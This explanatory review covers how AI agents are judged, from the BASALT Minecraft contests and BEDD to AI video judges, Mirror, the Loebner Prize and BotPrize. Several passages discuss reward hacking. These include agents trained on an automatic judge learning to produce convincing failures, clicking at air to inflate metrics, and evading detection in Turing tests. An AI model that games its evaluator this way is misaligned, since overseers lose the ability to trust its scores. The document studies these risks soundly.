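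The leaderboards don't measure how much agents improved between the two years either. Each score is relative to that year's competitors, and the 2022 group included human experts, so GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 can't be compared directly with KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021. The organisers could have linked the two scales by re-entering a few 2021 agents in 2022, although the change to ordinary mouse and keyboard controls would have made this difficult.

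### How the top teams of 2022 built their agents

GoUp, a team from the games company NetEase, noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. A version of VPT, trained further on the cave-finding demonstrations, controlled the walking. To find the targets, the team hand-labelled about 26,000 images of caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and trained networks to recognise them. Scripts handled most of the remaining steps.

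GoUp's house-building system took a lot of scripting. A network picked out flat ground, and a script tested the choice by moving the agent and checking how the image changed. The agent could then level the ground by digging or placing blocks, or try somewhere else. Further scripts built the pillars, walls and door one by one, using straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way. GoUp scored 1.11 on this task, and the next-best team scored 0.04.

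UniTeam trained no new model for its agent. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, explain the method:

1. VPT converts each moment of the demonstrations into a list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar lists.
2. During a test, VPT does the same for the agent's current situation.
3. The program finds the most similar moment in the demonstrations and copies the actions that the human player took next.
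4. It searches again when the two situations have drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds).

Malato and colleagues then used an image classifier to measure how often an agent found a cave, counting an attempt as successful if the agent spent more than five seconds in one. UniTeam's method succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 24% to 33% for three sizes of VPT fine-tuned on the same 100 demonstrations. UniTeam's method took 32 minutes to prepare, while the fine-tuned models took between 108 and 212 minutes.

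These results are a useful but partial check on the human judges, who had also ranked UniTeam first among the agents on FindCave and well ahead of the fine-tuned baseline. The researchers disabled the action that ends an episode, so they did not test whether the agent would stop once it had finished, as the original task required.

voggite was the work of Shu Ishida, a doctoral student at Oxford, and a supervisor. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, traces many of the baseline's failures to its memory, which covers only 6.4 seconds. On MakeWaterfall the baseline agent tended to empty its bucket in a random place and carry on exploring. On the building tasks it ran about and occasionally dropped materials. An agent that can't remember whether it has started building has no way to know which stage of the task it is in.

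To address this, Ishida treated the first use of an item as a signal that the stage had changed. After the agent used its bucket, a script turned it around, moved it backwards for five seconds and ended the episode, leaving it facing its waterfall from a distance. On building tasks, the agent became less likely to walk and more likely to keep placing things after it first used an item. Ishida had considered having a program discover the stages by grouping similar images from the demonstrations, but dropped the idea partly because a single image often doesn't reveal the stage.

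voggite also trained the network to pay more attention to rare actions. Its results were mixed. It did better than the baseline on MakeWaterfall, 0.43 to −0.23, and on BuildVillageHouse, but its score for the animal pen was almost identical to the baseline's.

### Where the scripts helped

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues expected good performance to require learning from human feedback, and they hoped that counting all four tasks would discourage scripts written for only one. GoUp wrote scripts for each task. On FindCave and the animal pen, GoUp averaged 0.30 and UniTeam 0.29, so almost all of GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks, where a script can place the water or the blocks.

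The organisers' expectation was still partly right. Neither winner could write a rule to recognise a cave or a good building site in an image, so both had people label tens of thousands of images. These labels are also human feedback, though much simpler than comparisons between an agent's attempts. Human knowledge replaced learning mainly in the stages that people could describe as a fixed sequence of actions.

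Scripts did not solve the tasks either. GoUp came closest to the human players on MakeWaterfall, where it still scored 0.73 below the weaker player. The 2021 leaderboard alone did not show how far the winning scripts were from competent play.

### Research prizes

The organisers knew that a team could place highly without doing the kind of research they wanted. Milani and colleagues describe two remedies. One is strict rules about methods, which the diamond contest had used, but these are hard to write and tiring to enforce. The other is separate prizes for research, which BASALT offered in 2022 while keeping its open rules. These prizes extended a single creativity prize that NotYourRL had won in 2021.

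AIcrowd set aside $5,000 for this. Its examples of work that might win included a well-supported negative result, an unusually good score for a given method, and a formula that predicts how much human data an agent needs. Five outside advisers each awarded $1,000 to one team after reading its description and watching its agent. They could also look at the scores. UniTeam and KABasalt got two votes each, and KAIROS got one.

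KAIROS won in 2021 with scripts. In 2022 it chose to follow the contest's aims more closely and came ninth of the 11 listed teams. Its new algorithm started from IQ-Learn, which obsidian used the year before. While the agent trained, people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model learned from their choices. The agent then trained on both imitation and the learned reward, with penalties for moving too far from the demonstrations. The top teams of 2021 had avoided this kind of live human feedback. Milani and colleagues say KAIROS earned its prize by keeping to the intent of the competition.

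KAIROS's average was −0.36, while the unmodified baseline scored −0.32. The difference is too small to show that the extra training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. KABasalt also planned to learn a reward model from people's preferences, and it finished slightly lower. The team spent much of its effort making VPT work with standard reinforcement learning software. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of getting these methods running in four months more than the methods' potential.

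The prizes got teams to try such methods, or at least rewarded them for it, but did not make the methods competitive. The prize money still favoured the leaderboard, where first place won $7,000. The advisers' votes were also a second human-judged contest, with five judges and no agreed standard. The advisers preferred elegant and ambitious approaches, so their votes are evidence of what experts found promising, not of what worked.

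### Who took part

In its first year BASALT attracted much less activity than the diamond contest.

| | BASALT 2021 | MineRL Diamond 2021 | BASALT 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 59 | 63 |
| Individuals | 358 | 468 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 1,190 | 504 |
| Submissions per team | 7 | 20 | 8 |

Only about five of the 2021 teams used a method of their own. The others modified or extended the organisers' baseline. Lack of publicity does not explain the low numbers, since the contest got coverage from VentureBeat and a popular machine learning channel on YouTube, and the organisers gave $500 computing grants to 26 of the 27 people who applied. Shah and colleagues offer four explanations:

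- The submission system was hard to use, partly because each entry needed four agents, and the contest's main page was confusing.
- Without a reward function, entrants found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent.
- The public leaderboard did not give them reliable feedback.
- Even FindCave, meant to be the easy task, was too hard for quick experiments.

Two of these explanations are consequences of human judging. A team in the diamond contest could score its agent overnight, while a BASALT team had to watch videos or wait for strangers to do so. Judging was slow for the organisers too. They announced the winners only about a week before the workshop, although they had fewer entries than expected and no live feedback to repeat. They recommended allowing three months in future.

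For 2022 the organisers added an introductory track that asked agents to craft a diamond shovel. A program rewarded each item obtained on the way, much as in the diamond contest, and kept the best score from 20 attempts. Kanervisto and colleagues had credited a similar beginners' track with increasing active participation in the 2021 diamond contest. Submissions to BASALT, whose main tasks are judged by humans, nearly doubled, and Milani and colleagues think the new track was part of the reason.

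More teams entered in 2022 than in 2021, but the number that beat the baseline on the published leaderboards rose only from seven to eight. Milani and colleagues infer that most of the new entrants were less experienced. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the 2022 baseline was built on VPT and was probably harder to beat.

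## BASALT after the competitions: recorded judgments, automatic judges and success checks

The 2022 contest appears to have been the last BASALT competition. When Milani and colleagues released the BEDD dataset in 2023, they counted two completed contests, and in October 2026 Ryu and colleagues were still testing their agent against the 2022 entries in the 2022 test worlds. Researchers could still use the tasks, but they now had to find and pay their own judges. Several later projects looked for ways to score Minecraft agents with less human judging or none.

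### A leaderboard without a contest

BEDD turns the 2022 contest into a benchmark that researchers can use at any time. Half of it is training material, consisting of 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with the key presses and mouse movements for every frame. Milani and colleagues count 95% of the recorded attempts as successes. They count an attempt as a success if the player ended the episode on purpose instead of dying or running out of time, regardless of how well the player did the task.

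The other half holds the 2022 judges' comparisons, along with the videos they watched. The comparisons cover 17 competitors, two of them human experts who were also authors of the BEDD paper. To add a new agent, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Train the agent. It may see only the screen image, and the researcher may not modify the game.
2. Record it attempting each task in 11 fixed test worlds.
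3. Ask people to compare its videos with the stored videos of the 17 competitors.
4. Combine the new answers with the old ones and compute TrueSkill ratings.

The restrictions in step 1 respond to earlier work on the diamond task. Some researchers had announced that they had solved it after giving their agents the full game state or simplifying how the game works.

Even with the stored answers, judging a new agent takes many hours. The judges spent 273 hours on the 3,049 comparisons, or about 5.4 minutes each. For every comparison they watched two videos, answered several questions and wrote a justification, which averaged 37 words. Houses took longest, at 6.2 minutes. Each competitor appears in about 359 comparisons on average, and judging a new agent that many times would take about 32 hours. A researcher could manage with fewer, since the other 17 ratings are already fairly certain, but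 every new version of the agent has to be judged again. Milani and colleagues therefore require human judges only for the final evaluation, and encourage automatic scoring during development.

### What a single verdict misses

For each pair, the judges picked a winner, answered at least one factual question, such as which player found a cave, and answered four to seven comparative questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. This gives 27,905 answers, including the overall verdicts.

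The extra answers show what a pass/fail check for a waterfall would miss. GoUp, the 2022 winner, made waterfalls at nearly the same rate as the human experts, but it did badly on every other question about the task, including whether it chose a good location and took a good photograph.

On FindCave, the answers helped locate a fault, which an overall rating couldn't have done. GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching areas likely to contain caves, but it rarely found one, so Milani and colleagues suspect the network that recognises caves.

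This breakdown rests on 394 comparisons among six competitors, or about 33 per competitor on each task. That is enough to show GoUp's large gaps on the waterfall task, but small differences between agents mean little. Milani and colleagues also suggest a useful test of the judges. The random agent should score poorly on every question except which player caused the least harm, since an agent that achieves nothing seldom damages a village.

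Milani and colleagues also looked for easily computed measures to track during training. People place blocks with the right mouse button, and the recorded players clicked it about 180 times while building a house, so an agent that clicks five times has probably built nothing. They warn against training on these measures because such measures "can be easily exploited". For example, an agent rewarded for right clicks could click at the air.

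### How an AI model scores a Minecraft video

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can look at the whole attempt instead of counting clicks. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score agents on a collection of 3,452 Minecraft tasks. The scoring works like this:

1. GPT-4o reads the task description and writes specific criteria under six headings: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity.
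2. Software takes one frame out of every 30 from the video, which is one every 1.5 seconds.
3. GPT-4o looks at these frames, cites evidence for each heading and gives a mark of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
4. To decide which of two videos is better, the software compares their marks.

On a batch of 30 samples, this was 8.1 times cheaper than human raters and 4.8 times faster.

Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement with people, but only on the 236 pairs of videos that had a clear winner. They asked 20 expert players to spend an hour each watching and rating videos. For pairs of videos, a player could prefer one, call a tie or say that both were bad. Leaving out the ties removes cases that are probably the hardest and are common in practice, since the 2022 BASALT judges called many of their comparisons draws.

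The 91.5 is also an F1 score, which Zheng and colleagues averaged over the six headings, not the share of pairs on which GPT-4o and the players agreed. F1 combines precision (how many of the judge's positive answers are right) with recall (how many of the true cases the judge catches). At predicting the better video, GPT-4o averaged 84 across task types. It scored 100 on survival and exploration tasks but only 62 on crafting, where two smaller models scored 73 and 80. Crafting depends on small details on the screen, which GPT-4o may have missed.

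Creativity gave the oddest result. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 on it when comparing pairs of videos, but when it marked single videos, its creativity marks had the weakest correlation with people's, at 0.63. Perhaps few pairs had a clear winner on creativity, and those that did were easy to judge. The players didn't agree closely on creativity either, with a correlation of 0.69. On task progress, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.78, against 0.83 between two people. These are the most encouraging results in the study because they suggest that GPT-4o is almost as good as a second human rater.

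Low marks are harder to interpret. On a waterfall-building task, the best of four agents averaged 0.25 for task progress. This agent was a version of VPT that OpenAI had trained to find diamonds. It receives no instructions, so it could not have known that the task was to build a waterfall. Agents that received instructions or a reference video scored 0.05 and 0.15. A researcher who sees an average of 0.2 on such a task should first check what an uninformed agent scores, as with the constant rewards on Hopper.

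### What other studies of automatic scoring found

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on agents that carry out tasks on websites. Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts as successes or failures, and 12 AI judges then labelled the same attempts. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, was right about 70% of the time when it labelled an attempt a success. Two experts who labelled the same sample agreed 89% of the time.

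The hand-written rules that the website benchmarks normally use were more precise than the AI judges, which wrongly pass many bad attempts. The rules' precision was 84%, but they recognised only 56% of the real successes. For example, a rule might fail an agent that found a valid listing the rule's writer hadn't thought of.

Lù and colleagues also asked the judges about unintended side effects, such as buying things the user hadn't requested. This is close to BASALT's requirement that an agent not harm the village. When GPT-4o mini, a small model, was the judge, only about 7% of the side effects it reported were real. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the figures are a poor guide to how well judges perform today. They do show that a judge's accuracy on success is a poor predictor of its accuracy on harm.

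Some builders of Minecraft benchmarks went back to rules. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from MCU's tasks but replaced the AI judge with "milestones" that a program checks, such as whether the agent holds an item or stands near a place and faces it. To test the milestones, people rated attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when the agent had passed every milestone and below 3 when it had failed them all. That is reassuring, but averages don't show how often the milestone results and the ratings conflicted on individual attempts.

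Ju and colleagues also needed human labour, even though they used rules. AI models wrote the tasks and milestones, but people screened the 1,039 results and threw out 226. People were judging the tests instead of the agents, which is worthwhile if many agents will take the same test.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to check buildings made from 723 instructions, including some that it calls "creative requests". A program can't measure creativity, so these instructions specify features it can measure, such as asymmetry or ceilings of different heights. People who tried the tasks scored between 90% and 99% on every measure, so the rules seldom reject competent work. But a lopsided box also counts as asymmetric, and a judge asked to find the more creative building would be unlikely to choose it.

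### When the judge becomes the reward

Shah had opposed automatic scoring for BASALT because entrants could train agents on the evaluator, and the agents might then learn to exploit its mistakes.

The first half of this argument has held up well. Zheng and colleagues' software can pass the AI judge's scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Lù and colleagues list training rewards among the uses of a good judge, and Lee and colleagues advertise their rules as a "readymade reward function". An entrant to a contest with an AI judge wouldn't need the organisers' copy, since anyone can pay to use GPT-4o.

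The second half depends on how often the judge is wrong and how those mistakes affect training. Lù and colleagues focus on precision because a common training method teaches the agent to imitate the attempts that the judge accepts. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge accepts 80% of real successes and 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, the judge accepts 40 successes and 10 failures out of 100 attempts, so 80% of the training examples are good. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the judge accepts 4 successes and 19 failures, so only about 17% are good.

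The same judge is therefore much less useful on tasks that agents rarely complete, which include most BASALT tasks. The failures it accepts are also the ones that look most like successes to it, so imitating them teaches the agent to produce convincing failures, even though no one intends to deceive.

There is some evidence on the other side. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026), in *WATERFALL*, which has nothing to do with the Minecraft task, let an AI judge steer training:

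1. An AI model writes ten different reward functions for the same environment.
2. Software trains a separate agent on each.
3. A vision-language model watches videos of the agents in pairs and picks the better one. It never sees the environment's real score.
4. An AI model keeps, drops or rewrites each reward function in light of the results, and training continues.

Agents trained this way did better on the environments' real rewards than agents trained by the rival methods, including some that had more information about the task, so an imperfect judge can improve real performance. Each agent trains on a reward function written as code, and the judge only helps to decide which of these functions survive. This leaves less room to exploit the judge's mistakes than training on its scores directly. Triantafyllidis and colleagues still took precautions against "hallucinated success", in which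 the judge reports a success that didn't happen. The system records contradictory evidence and doubtful endings so that it doesn't rely only on a count of successes.

None of these five studies trained an agent directly on an AI judge's scores and then asked people whether the agent had really improved. That experiment would test Shah's worry properly, and until someone runs it in Minecraft, the worry is well founded but unproven there. The BEDD rule that people must do the final evaluation is a sensible safeguard. Researchers can use an AI judge freely during development, and if an agent has learned to exploit that judge, its human ratings should lag behind its automatic ones.

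### Mirror's results on the BASALT tasks

Ryu and colleagues didn't follow that rule when they tested Mirror, the MIT system that had also set a record for finding diamonds without practice in the game. Mirror is the most interesting new entry on the BASALT tasks because it learns them from videos of people, with no reward function and no record of which keys the people pressed. It has two parts. The first is a planner, a large video-generating model that the researchers trained on Minecraft recordings and then on the demonstrations for one BASALT task. The second is a smaller model that turns video into actions, and it learns like this:

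1. The planner looks at what the agent has seen so far and generates a video of the next 1.6 seconds, as a human player might continue.
2. The action model guesses which keys and mouse movements would make the planned video come true. At first its guesses are useless.
3. The agent carries out the guess, with some random variation added, and records what actually happens on the screen.
4. The action model trains on this record, learning that these actions produced that change.

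Step 4 works even when the agent fails to follow the plan, because the record still correctly shows what the actions did. The random variation helps when the agent gets stuck. If it has never mined a block, the planner keeps generating videos of the block breaking until the agent happens to take the right action, which the action model can then learn. Five hours of gameplay were enough to produce the results below.

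Ryu and colleagues ran Mirror in the 11 test worlds from 2022 and took the contest entrants' attempts from BEDD's stored videos. They report the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Task | Mirror | Mirror, trained on recorded key presses | UniTeam | KAIROS | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
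| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

With 11 worlds, one success changes an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points. On FindCave, Mirror found 9 caves and UniTeam found 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Mirror's 4 waterfalls are more impressive, because none of the eight other learned agents in the comparison made a successful one. Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to do the waterfall task by learning alone. That may be true only under the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls that the contest adopted in 2022, since obsidian's agent had learned to pour a waterfall and stay near it in 2021.

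The table shows that on BASALT Mirror beats every method that doesn't use hand-written rules, as the body of the paper claims. It doesn't support the abstract's broader claim that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered task knowledge. GoUp, which relies on scripts, matches Mirror on the waterfall task and beats it on both building tasks, and it averages 45% over the four tasks, against 30% for Mirror.

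### What "objective criteria" leave out

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the BASALT tasks are deliberately fuzzy, but say they used "objective criteria for fairness", presumably meaning that every method faces the same test regardless of a judge's preferences. On FindCave, an attempt succeeds if the agent enters a cave or ravine. On MakeWaterfall, the agent must place the water and end the episode with the waterfall in view.

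Ryu and colleagues quote the waterfall task and underline "beautiful", "aesthetic" and "nice" to show how hard it is to specify. Their success criterion covers none of these qualities. An agent passes whether it pours water down a muddy bank and looks at it from two blocks away or frames a tall waterfall against the mountains. The FindCave criterion doesn't check whether the agent recognised the cave and stopped, so an agent that wandered into a cave by accident and out again would pass.

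The timing rule for the waterfall is generous too. Mirror has no access to human key presses, so the researchers trained its planner to generate a grey screen where a person would have ended the episode. They count either that screen or reaching the time limit as the agent's decision to stop. An agent that never chooses to stop and take its photograph can therefore still succeed if the waterfall is in view when time runs out.

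The criteria aren't arbitrary, however. On FindCave they rank UniTeam above GoUp and GoUp above KAIROS, as the human judges did in 2022. On MakeWaterfall they require the waterfall to appear in the final frame, which is stricter than checking for running water. According to the BEDD judges, GoUp made waterfalls at nearly the human rate, but it passes only 36% of the time under these criteria, partly because its scripts can leave it frozen underwater after it empties the bucket. The final-frame requirement rules out the worst photographs but not all the bad ones.

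On the house task, the success check's results differ from the judges' ratings. GoUp passes the check 91% of the time, close to the 100% for people, but the 2022 judges had rated its houses far below those of both human players. Ryu and colleagues spell out their criteria only for the cave and the waterfall, so readers can't tell whether a house had to match the style of the village to pass, which the judges had been asked to consider.

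Pass/fail scoring also hides differences among agents that fail. Mirror, UniTeam and KAIROS all score zero on the animal pen, but the 2022 judges could still rate UniTeam's failures above KAIROS's. This matters for research on hard tasks, where most progress is improvement among agents that still fail.

Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to human ones, and show pictures. BEDD's judging procedure could test this claim, and Milani and colleagues had released the judging website along with the data. Giving Mirror as many comparisons as the average 2022 competitor would take about 32 hours of judging at BEDD's pace, while training the planner on general Minecraft video took roughly 4,700 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

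## Early contests with human judges: the Loebner Prize, BotPrize and Minecraft settlements

Human judges were ranking AI systems long before BASALT. Judges in the Loebner Prize began chatting with programs in 1991, and from 2008 judges in BotPrize fought computer-controlled characters in a shooting game. In both contests, they rated how human a system seemed. Since 2018, judges in a third contest have walked around Minecraft towns built by programs and rated their quality, which is closer to what BASALT's judges do.

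### The first Loebner contest

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, launched an annual contest based on this test in 1990. The best program each year won a small prize, and Loebner offered $100,000 for the first to pass the full test.

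*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, which Shieber helped to referee at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The organisers expected every program to fail the real test, so they made it easier. Each entrant chose one topic, and judges had to chat about it naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited ten judges with no special knowledge of computing through a newspaper advertisement. The judges conversed with six programs and two human "confederates", who typed from a back room. Equipment failures had kept out two more confederates and cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to 7.

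The scoring worked like this:

1. Each judge talked with all eight competitors without knowing which were programs.
2. The judge ranked the eight from least to most human.
3. The judge drew a line through the ranking, with the supposed programs on one side and the supposed people on the other.
4. The program with the highest average rank won.

The line had no effect on the prize. On average, the two people ranked above all six programs, but five of the ten judges placed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Across all six programs, judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 judgments.

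The rules may have caused some of those mistakes. Judges knew that at least two competitors were people, and there were exactly two, so a judge who mistook a confederate for a program also had to mistake a program for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

### How programs won

Weintraub's program used the methods of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot. It reacted to keywords and repeated the judge's own sentences with the pronouns swapped, often ungrammatically. But Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so nonsense counted as staying on topic. This was specification gaming by the programmer rather than the program, and Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for it.

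Shieber calls the trick "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because evasive and irrelevant answers are typical of paranoia. Weizenbaum mocked the result by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

The ban on trickery also protected the programs. When Shieber asked how to expose the winning entry, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade.

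Later entrants gave their programs personalities. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong views on the previous night's news from the White House. It narrowly beat a program that posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. By then the rules also controlled typing speed, so that judges couldn't identify a program by how fast it answered.

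### Criticism and the end of the prize

Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose and came far too early. He contrasted it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, offered in 1959 and won in 1977, which set a precise goal just beyond the technology of the time. He then imagined a yearly flying prize that began in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and since nobody can invent the wing in a year, everyone else builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the organisers announce that flight has made little progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and birds all along. Shieber would have preferred an award for promising research, with experts choosing the winners much as they do for Nobel prizes.

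Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called the Loebner Prize a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner joked that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) reports that Loebner's serious defence was that the contest measured the state of the art in AI. The 1991 contest does little to support this defence, because nearly all the entrants were amateurs and AI researchers had mostly stayed away. Epstein nevertheless concluded from it that there had been "little progress" since ELIZA.

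The Loebner Prize organisers fixed some faults by dropping the single-topic restriction in 1995 and, from 2010, giving judges 25 minutes with each pair of competitors. The ranking still depended on who judged. In 2011 a panel of children also scored the four finalists and put the main contest's winner last. For the final contest, in 2019, the organisers abandoned the Turing test. Members of the public chatted with 17 bots that they knew were bots, and Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won for a fifth time, but nobody ever won the $100,000 grand prize.

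There is little evidence that the prize changed research outside the contest. Language researchers were already testing systems on narrow tasks with measurable results, and Shieber thought even those tests rewarded engineering tricks. The large language models that later did well in Turing tests grew out of research on predicting text, much as the flight analogy would suggest. The prize did contribute to writing about the Turing test, including Brian Christian's book about serving as a confederate in 2009.

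### Goostman and the confederate effect

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 33% of the 30 judges that it was human. Turing had predicted that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Warwick treated the remaining 30% as a pass mark, although Turing had not proposed one. The same bot had convinced 29% of judges in 2012, so it went from failing to passing by gaining about one judge in 30. By this standard Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991, though only in conversations on its own topic.

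Goostman's programmers gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, so judges forgave its bad English and ignorance. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4." As with PARRY, the programmers lowered the judges' expectations until the program could meet them.

Judges also mistake humans for computers, which researchers call the confederate effect. In the 1991 contest, three judges classified Cynthia Clay, a confederate who talked about Shakespeare, as a computer. One of them thought no human could know so much about the subject. In 2003, each of the two confederates received the rating "definitely a machine" from two judges.

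A verdict of "human" therefore measures how well a competitor fits the judge's idea of how a person behaves. It doesn't measure knowledge, which counted against Clay, or the ability to do anything useful. BASALT's judges also said which player seemed more human-like, but they judged separately which one did the task better.

### Controlled Turing tests since 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a more careful experiment than any of the contests. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, fixed their hypotheses in advance, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system side by side, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges weren't just guessing. The table shows how often judges picked the AI system over the person.

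| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain a win, because the model must seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument is only partly convincing, because much of the persona is about style, and judges gave linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts more often than anything else.

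Even ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o did without a persona. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from AI. Most judges made small talk, but the most accurate ones said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The 1991 rules banned roughly these tactics.

The pass mark is still in dispute. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes one common reading, under which a machine passes if no more than about two-thirds of judges identify it. GPT-4.5 without a persona, which was judged human 36% of the time, would just pass by that rule. Jones and Bergen require a result not significantly below 50%, and it fell short of that among the students. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also points out that by the test's own logic a machine can't do better than 50%. Judges who couldn't tell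 GPT-4.5 from a person would pick each half the time, so the 73% rate for GPT-4.5 with a persona means they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, using GPT-4, and only one participant misidentified the model. They call claims that language models have passed the test premature. But GPT-4 is an older model, and nobody can say how much the stricter rules mattered without testing the same model under both the stricter and looser rules.

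*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the result is also consistent with judges being right about twice as often as wrong.

### BotPrize

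Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University in Australia started BotPrize in 2008 to find a game character that players would mistake for a person. The contest used Unreal Tournament 2004, a first-person shooter. In the first edition, a judge joined ten-minute matches against a human player and a bot, and rated each from 1 (not humanlike) to 5 (human). The organisers switched off chat, hid the competitors behind random names, and gave bots only information that a human player could reasonably have. No bot that year was rated higher than any human, and no bot won the prize in the next three contests.

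In the 2012 BotPrize, bots and a similar number of humans fought each other for points, and each carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot (UT Austin, *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, 2012). Two bots shared the prize. Players took them for humans more than half the time (Discover, *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human*, 2012). The human players were judged human only 41.4% of the time on average, a large confederate effect. Unlike the Loebner confederates, they were trying to win the match rather than seem human, which may have made them look more mechanical.

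The two winners imitated different things. UT^2, by Risto Miikkulainen and two doctoral students at the University of Texas, drew on earlier observations of human players and on neural networks evolved by trial and selection. MirrorBot, by the Romanian programmer Mihai Polceanu, copied the behaviour of whoever it was facing. Like ELIZA in conversation, it reflected people's own behaviour back to them, and they found it human. Discover also reports that researchers credited the bots' deliberately imperfect play.

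Researchers in Valencia rebuilt the contest for 2026 in a newer game and added a second kind of judging. In BotPrize's *Unity FPS · Human-Like AI Challenge*, the final score is the average of two shares of "human" verdicts, one from judges who played in the match and one from judges who watched videos.

| Competitor | Judges in the match | Judges watching video | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 (human) | 100% | 77% | 88% |
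| Player1 (human) | 100% | 44% | 72% |
| PepeBot | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| ADANN | 7% | 21% | 14% |

Neither bot passed. Judges who played in the match recognised both human players every time, but to judges watching on video, one of those players looked only slightly more human than PepeBot. Two people are too few to prove that watching is less reliable than playing, but the possibility matters for BASALT, whose judges only watched videos.

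BotPrize influenced other research on games. It was the first research framework to turn the Turing test into a contest between game characters, and researchers have since run similar tests in other games. The UT^2 team also released its bot. There is no comparable sign of influence outside game AI.

### The Minecraft settlement contest

The Generative Design in Minecraft contest (GDMC) asks entrants to write a program that builds a settlement on a map they have never seen. *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021) stresses that no computable function determines how good a settlement is, which was also BASALT's starting point. The original plan, *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), has the organisers run every program on the same three maps and remove the entrants' names. Judges then walk around each map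 from its centre, thinking about how a player would survive there. They can also visit the untouched map for comparison.

The judges, who include experts in AI, game design and urban planning, mark four qualities. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) describes the first three roughly as follows:

- **Adaptability:** how well the settlement suits the terrain, in its overall layout and in its details.
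- **Functionality:** what it offers to players and to the game's villagers.
- **Narrative:** how well the settlement itself tells a story about its history and its inhabitants.
- **Aesthetics:** how good it looks.

A picture in MIT Technology Review (2020) shows a house on top of an enormous rock arch where nobody can reach it. The house might score well on looks and badly on function, so a single score wouldn't be enough.

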